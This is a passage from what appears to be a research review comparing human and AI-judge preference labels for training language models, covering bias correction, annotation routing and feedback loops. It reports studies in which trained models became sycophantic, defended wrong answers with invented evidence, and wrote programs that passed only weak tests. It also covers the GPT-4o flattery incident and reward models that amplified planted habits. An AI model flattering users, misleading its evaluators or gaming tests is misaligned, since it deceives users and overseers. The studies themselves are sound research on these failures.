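The judge's labels were also more consistent than people's. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and found a rate of 35% for people and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt. Since the judge was this consistent but no closer to the human majority than one more person, it probably repeats many of the same mistakes.

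They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and had people compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The learner won 44% of comparisons before this training, 50% after training on GPT-4's labels and 55% after training on human labels. The human judgements came from a small pool of crowdworkers, so part of the five-point advantage may reflect their tastes, including a preference for long answers.

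Dubois and colleagues mixed 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of their labels at random to imitate people more faithfully. Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If 80% of labels favour an answer, 65% still do after the flips. Training on the noisy labels produced a worse learner, with a win rate of 43%, but the labels predicted how training methods would rank with human feedback.

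They also reproduced overoptimisation. With human labels, the learner's win rate rose and then fell as training continued. When GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, the fall disappeared. Dubois and colleagues think the noise in human labels made the human-trained reward model easier to exploit. The fall probably also disappeared because a judge cannot detect faults that came from its own labels. GPT-4 rated choosing the best of 1,024 answers far above reinforcement learning, but people preferred reinforcement learning.

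### Noise and bias

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and of model feedback as low-noise and high-bias. Noise is error that varies from label to label and averages out, while bias is error that goes in the same direction each time.

Suppose a team wants to know what share of users prefer a new model to the old one, and the true share is near 50%. With n human labels, the typical error is √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 labels. With N labels from a model judge that overrates the new model by 5 points, the typical error is √(0.05² + 0.25/N). The table uses prices from Lee and colleagues and assumes human labels are right on average, which is not always true.

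| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | Model labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.70 | 10 | 15.8 points | 112 | 6.9 points |
| $67 | 100 | 5.0 points | 1,117 | 5.2 points |
| $670 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 11,167 | 5.0 points |

Model labels are the better choice on a small budget. A team that can afford more than about 100 human labels will get a more accurate estimate from them than from any number of uncorrected model labels. For example, if only 48% of users prefer the new model, the judge's estimate will be about 53% however many pairs it labels, and the team will release the worse model.

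Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the spread of the models' answers to each question with the spread of human answers. Together, the models matched the human spread about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per question would. Li, Yu and Li estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise this to at most 4.0 labels.

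Averaging the errors of 32 models left 34–44% of the variation, compared with about 3% if the errors had been unrelated. Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate judges were partly redundant. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two top judges with weaker but less similar ones made the majority vote slightly more accurate. These tasks have a few fixed answers, so the numbers may differ for preferences between long texts.

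### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

We can estimate the judge's bias from a small set of human labels. Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 58% of 10,000 pairs. People and the judge then both label another 100 pairs. The judge prefers the new model in 60% of these, and people prefer it in 55%. The estimated bias is 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 5 = 53%. Pooling the human and model labels would only reduce the bias. For example, a mixture of 20% human and 80% model labels still has four fifths of it.

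The correction is more precise when the judge and people disagree on fewer individual pairs. With these numbers of labels and a true share near 50%, the typical error is 3.2 points if they disagree on 10% of pairs, 4.5 points at 20% and 5.9 points at 35%. Using the 100 human labels alone would give a typical error of 5.0 points, so at AlpacaFarm's disagreement rate of about 35%, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge. Giving the judge less weight avoids this, but would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 9%.

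Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. Their main method corrects the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO):

1. The judge labels a large set of pairs.
2. The judge also labels the smaller set that people have labelled.
3. On the smaller set, the program calculates the DPO loss with the judge's labels and again with the human labels. The difference estimates the bias in the loss.
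4. The program subtracts this difference from the loss on the large set and trains the learner on the result.

The human-labelled answers often come from a different model than the answers in the large set, which creates a covariate shift between the two sets. Xia and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble those in the large set. If one answer in a pair is twice as likely to appear in the large set as in the human-labelled set, and the other is 1.5 times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 1.5 = 3.

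Under their stronger set of assumptions, and leaving out constants, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most about

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

where N is the number of model labels, n the number of human labels, ν the rate at which judge and people disagree, and v a measure of how complex the learner's policy class is. More model labels shrink only the first term. The second term shrinks with more human labels or a better judge.

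Xia and colleagues tested the method with judges they had deliberately biased, which agreed with the target labels on only 63–67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table gives win rates for three versions of DPO.

| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | Target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
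| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. It also helped on summaries when only 5% of pairs had target labels. But no people labelled data for these tests. A sentiment model supplied the target labels for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for people on the other two tasks. The same models judged the results. Under a separate GPT judge, the gains were smaller, at 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 points on dialogue.

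A second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption that DPO makes about preferences. Its results were mixed, since the separate judge rated its summaries slightly below those of the uncorrected version. The experiments therefore show that the correction can move a learner toward a chosen source of labels, but they do not yet show how much it would help with real human preferences.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a team with several judges usually does better to keep them all and use human labels to calibrate them than to use the labels to pick the best ones. Calibrating a judge means adjusting its stated confidence to match how often it is right.

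### Sending the hard cases to people

Human labels help most where the model is likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) finds these cases without needing the correct labels. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. RLTHF then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label it was trained on. Strong agreement suggests that the pair is easy and GPT-4o labeled it correctly. Because strong disagreement suggests a mistake, RLTHF flips the most extreme of these labels and sends the next most extreme to people to label. It trains a new reward model on the human labels and the easy pairs, then repeats the process.

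On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less, and repeating the process without people brought almost no improvement.

Learners trained on the resulting labels beat the baseline in 58.1% of dialogue comparisons, compared with 55.7% for fully human labels and 49.2% for GPT-4o's labels alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so they do not show what people would prefer. The accuracies are also surprisingly high, since reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on all the human labels for similar data reached only 72–79%. The labels Xu and colleagues tested against may have been easier to predict than ordinary human choices.

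Other methods use uncertainty as the sign of difficulty. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) send each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the label is. They set two uncertainty thresholds to keep the overall error rate below a chosen limit with high probability, and cut annotation costs by about 79% on common benchmarks. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) route between a reward model and a strong LLM judge. They report that strong judges generalize better to unfamiliar inputs than reward models trained on human preferences do, but cost much more to run.

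*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) sends experts the cases on which several models disagree. The experts' decisions go into a written codebook that the models then follow, so one decision can settle many later labels. However, mistakes that all the models share produce no disagreement, and results from the panel of 32 judges suggest that such mistakes are common. Having people label only the hard pairs also makes the judge's bias harder to estimate, because its error rate on those pairs will overstate its error rate on the rest. A team that wants to correct its judge therefore also needs human labels on a random sample.

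A small set of human labels can replace a much larger one, even without a judge. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier on a model's internal activity to extend a few human labels to many more pairs. In a small test with human raters, a learner trained on these labels won 76.2% of comparisons against one trained on 50,000 original labels, about 100 times as many human labels as the classifier used. This result used IPO, a relative of DPO, but with DPO itself, the learner trained on the original labels did better.

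### Expert work and robots

Experts remain the usual standard where a wrong judgement can do serious harm. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts for feedback in medicine, law and employment. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that business executives face, also favours human evaluation for open-ended tasks. The one model judge it tested showed biases already known from other studies. The human scores in *EuroExec* are hard to reproduce, though, because other experts would score somewhat differently and few organisations can bring the same experts back for each new model.

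In robotics, the most common judgement is whether an attempt succeeded. In RECAP, which trains a robot on its better-than-expected actions, a person gives this label, but a vision-language model could watch the recording and give it instead. The model's overall agreement with people would not reliably show how much its errors harm training. Suppose that early in training a robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the model mislabels 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. It agrees with people 95% of the time, but it marks 95 real successes and 45 failures as successful, so about a third of the attempts that the robot learns to repeat are failures. A person who checked only those 140 attempts would catch 45 of the model's 50 mistakes. Once the robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts, the same error rates produce only 5 false successes among the 860 attempts marked as successful.

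## Which biases do human and model feedback carry into training?

People tend to reward answers that agree with them, sound confident or run long, and they approve mistakes that they can't easily spot. Model judges share some of these biases and have others. A learner trained on such feedback acquires the biases along with the skill, and can become far more biased than the feedback itself.

### Agreement with the user

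*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in human comparisons of answers that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A simple statistical model then predicted the human choice from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

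In another test, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user over a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

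To reduce sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation that the reward model scored. Choosing the best of several answers with this request gave consistently less sycophantic results than choosing without it. When a model prompted to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the request picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have picked one only about 25% of the time, because for some misconceptions none of the answers was truthful.

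A preference for agreement is a problem only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong in three sets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries. The difference was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

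The datasets diverged most when it was wrong to agree with the claim. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A general human preference for flattery would not produce that pattern, so the bias seems to depend largely on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest selecting a broader range of annotators and rebalancing the data before training, but they did not test either remedy.

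### Work that people cannot check

A second bias appears when people have too little time or knowledge to find errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive or are long. They tested whether training makes this worse. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Forty-five people judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

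| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% before training, 70.2% after |
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 18.3 points more after training |

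Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the first model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The second wrote programs that were still incorrect and harder to read, but that passed the simple tests people tended to write.

A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the story experiments. The training code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the learner could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. One of the original authors replied that this omission was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

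The critics repeated one of the three settings with a newer model, full stories and a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from including the missing text. They did not repeat the human study, and the programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The 2024 results show what a learner does when its reward cannot depend on being right, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

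### Choices that people do not remember making

Training on comparisons also assumes that people have stable preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption with a method from psychology. Fifty people compared pairs of model answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. People failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Many gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

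The 91% figure suggests that many of the choices were only weakly held. A more direct sign is that the participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The 91% is not an error rate for training data, because an ordinary annotation program records the choice before anyone can swap it.

To measure the damage from unstable labels, Wu then trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although it changed which answer the model preferred in 11% of pairs. Many of the changes evidently cancelled out, with some wrong predictions becoming right. The usual accuracy test would barely detect the problem, but the difference in reward between good and bad answers also shrank, falling by half when 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model and 33% for a larger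 one.

Which labels were wrong mattered as much as how many were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest difference left most of it intact. People's choices are probably also least stable on close pairs.

With half of the labels reversed, the data contained no information about quality. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was then no better than picking one at random, but the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers increased. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, so random label errors had produced a consistent preference for long answers. Wu recommends asking annotators how confident they are, or having them state their criteria before they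 choose, but did not measure whether either helps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

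In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. The account is a diagnosis after the event and gives no measurement of how much each change contributed.

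OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases. Later measurements make this plausible. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user profile before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average.

Testing missed the problem because it relied on similar signals, and measuring users' approval cannot show that a model has learned to seek it. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions.

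OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, then restored the previous version of the model, a rollback that took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account reports how well these measures worked.

### What model judges prefer

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured biases towards length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in four reward models and three general language models used as judges. For each bias, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. Both versions had therefore been through the rewriter and differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair.

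The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The rate would be lower on ordinary answers, because these pairs were built to expose the biases. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they conflicted with people more than half the time. The general language models chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

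The remedy was to add training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated bias, so that the reward model learned to penalize that bias. Conflict with people fell to 32.5% on average, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

| Bias | Change in conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
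| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The remedy made these reward models worse on flattery and lists because they had not been overrating either feature. They chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and lists about as often. Correcting a reward model for a bias without first comparing its preferences with people's can therefore create a bias in the opposite direction.

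*Answer order* affects people as well as models. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, without mentioning position as a reason. Lee and colleagues averaged a model judge's verdicts over both orders, which cancels the bias if position adds the same amount to either answer but requires running the judge twice. People may remember the first comparison if asked twice, but showing them the answers in random order at least turns the bias into noise.

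*Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to favour its own text or that of related models. It is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. A fair test has to compare the judge's choices with those of people or unrelated judges on the same answers. *Preference leakage*, a term researchers introduced in 2025, is the version that arises in training. If one model writes a learner's training examples and later judges the learner, it may reward the learner for phrasing copied from those examples. The same can happen when the writer and the judge are different models from the same family.

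The obvious remedy is to use a judge from an unrelated model family. In tests by Xia and colleagues, the measured gains were smaller when a GPT model judged the results than when the judge was the Claude model that had supplied the target labels. Leakage could explain the gap, but so could ordinary differences between the judges' preferences.

Model judges also change their choices under pressure. Wu had 15 models compare pairs of answers and then told them, wrongly, which answer they had chosen. Nine of them accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time. But when Wu reported the choice correctly and pressed the models to change it, they did so at a median rate of 91.4% across 13 models. A judge's prompt should therefore not hint at the answer that the person running the judge expects.

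Written instructions can introduce a bias too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, and had a judge model convert them into grading rules. A small model trained on rules that stressed these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rules that played them down. When the values were picked at random, stressing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

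### Which biases come from human data

A preference for lists is the clearest case of a bias learned from preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the training data for the four reward models as human choices. When only one of the two answers in that data had a list, the answer with the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. People in the new experiment also preferred lists, so the models had learned a real preference.

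The answer with jargon won only 54.4% of the time in the training data, but the reward models favored jargon far more than people in the experiment did. The models seem to have amplified a slight association in the data. Across all five biases, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

The bias toward flattery has several sources. The reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did, which fits the idea that they learned it from preference data. The general language models favoured it much more, so their training or instructions must have added to the bias. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training also contributed.

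Self-preference depends on how closely the judge resembles the writer, so it can arise without human labels. Both people and models are sensitive to order, but the evidence here does not show whether models learned this from people.

### Why a consistent bias grows

A slightly biased reward model can produce a very biased learner. Training with a KL penalty of weight τ multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this makes an unwanted feature more common exactly when answers with the feature get a larger average multiplier than answers without it.

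Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that people prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives flattering answers an advantage of log(55/45), or about 0.2. As the penalty gets weaker, training moves further towards the reward:

| Penalty (τ) | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Answers that flatter after training |
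|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

Suppose instead that people make just as many mistakes but lean neither way. The advantage is zero, and the share stays at 20% however far training goes. In practice, a limited number of labels will show a small lean by chance. Collecting more labels removes that lean, but a real one would remain and only be measured more precisely.

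A reward model can also encourage flattery even when it gives flattering answers a lower average reward than plain ones. Suppose all plain answers get a reward of 0.5, while 95% of flattering answers get 0 and the other 5% get 5, for an average of 0.25. With a strong penalty (τ = 10), training slightly reduces the share of flattering answers, from 20% to 19.7%. With a weaker penalty (τ = 1), their share rises to 56%, because training concentrates on the few that score extremely well.

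In this calculation, a model that never flatters at the start does not begin to, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops flattery from increasing. In the example with the table, it would subtract 0.2 from the reward of every flattering answer. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement.

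The same difference between random and consistent errors explains why extra labels from one model add little. If five people each misjudge a pair 30% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 16% of the time. With 25 people, it is wrong about 2% of the time. But a model that misjudges 30% of pairs because it overrates jargon will misjudge the same pairs no matter how many times it labels them.

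Panels of different models have a similar limit. If the errors of any two judges have correlation c, averaging n judges leaves a share c + (1 − c)/n of a single judge's error variance. For the 32 models that Li, Yu and Li tested, the remaining variance implies a correlation of about 0.32 to 0.42. At 0.32, at least 32% of the variance would remain however many judges were averaged. People's errors also overlap, for instance when most of them like a confident tone, so averaging cancels them only in part.

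### When the learner shapes the comparisons

Judging the learner's latest answers keeps the reward model up to date, but it also lets the learner influence the data. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* how this can strengthen a habit that no judge wants. They trained a model so that, when a request included the words "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality.

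In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the winning answer contained the word, while in 0.1% only the losing answer did. In a survey of people, the figures were 36% and 1%. This gap can arise even if neither people nor models like the word. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer won, not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as quality. During reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

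Reward models from other developers also made the word more common when used to choose among this learner's answers, even though they gave lower scores to answers containing it when everything else was equal. This happened because they correctly scored the better answers higher, and those answers contained the word. The effect disappeared only when answers with and without the word were equally good. Hahm and colleagues got similar results with more harmful habits, including promoting a brand and claiming that one sex is superior.

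They tried three reward models designed to resist such errors. WARM averages several reward models, InfoRM is meant to discard irrelevant features, and RRM trains on extra pairs that help separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The last column of the table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

| Reward model | Highest share of answers containing the word | Win rate |
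|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The two methods that limited the habit also limited the improvement. Collecting fresh comparisons in each round did little about the habit in the second and third rounds. It largely suppressed the habit by the fifth, but quality then improved more slowly too. The fresh comparisons suppressed the habit because nearly every new answer contained the word by then, so the word no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones.

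Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. A small share of pairs with the pattern might be enough, since the habit still grew when 5% of the pairs in an otherwise normal dataset had it.

### When users' reactions become lessons

A learner that trains on its users' reactions creates another loop, since its training affects the work that users react to next. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed this loop for up to a year. A 600-million-parameter model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, where a separate program played the user. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. A 100-point test tracked its progress from a starting score of about 13.

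| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 | Average score later |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's record of the true outcome | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The learner itself, after hearing the user | 15 | 5 on day 365 |
| A separate model that scored the user's reaction | 23 | – |
| The same, but ignoring reactions without a clear verdict | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

When the learner judged its own work, it improved to 52 points in the first six days and then lost the entire gain. An early version of the separate judge, which is not in the table, worked with a simulated user who reacted plainly to the outcome. The next version, in the table's third row, was tested with users who reacted more as people do. It failed because users who had given up often thanked the assistant warmly for trying, and the judge scored this as success. In three of the five runs with this version, the learner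 trained on one to three such failures on the first night and fell to between 0 and 3 points. People's habit of praising a struggling robot would mislead such a judge in the same way.

The stricter judge first checked whether the reaction evaluated the result. This cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. Their scores then fell, although their lessons remained mostly correct. They had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the runs that used the true outcome, but Kongsilp did not establish that this caused the decline.

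Across 97 two-week runs, those that learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, since a learner that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is a fairer test because all the runs start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 points or below. The setting was narrow, however, because the users were simulated and most of the learner's gains and losses were in its ability to complete a purchase at all.

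In a second set of tests, a model with 1.7 billion parameters handled customer service, and the customers could not see whether their bookings or orders had changed. The stricter judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, possibly because about three quarters of the training examples came from airline tasks, while the test also covered two other subjects. Kongsilp recommends relying on a user's reaction alone only when the user could check the result, and otherwise combining it with evidence of what happened.
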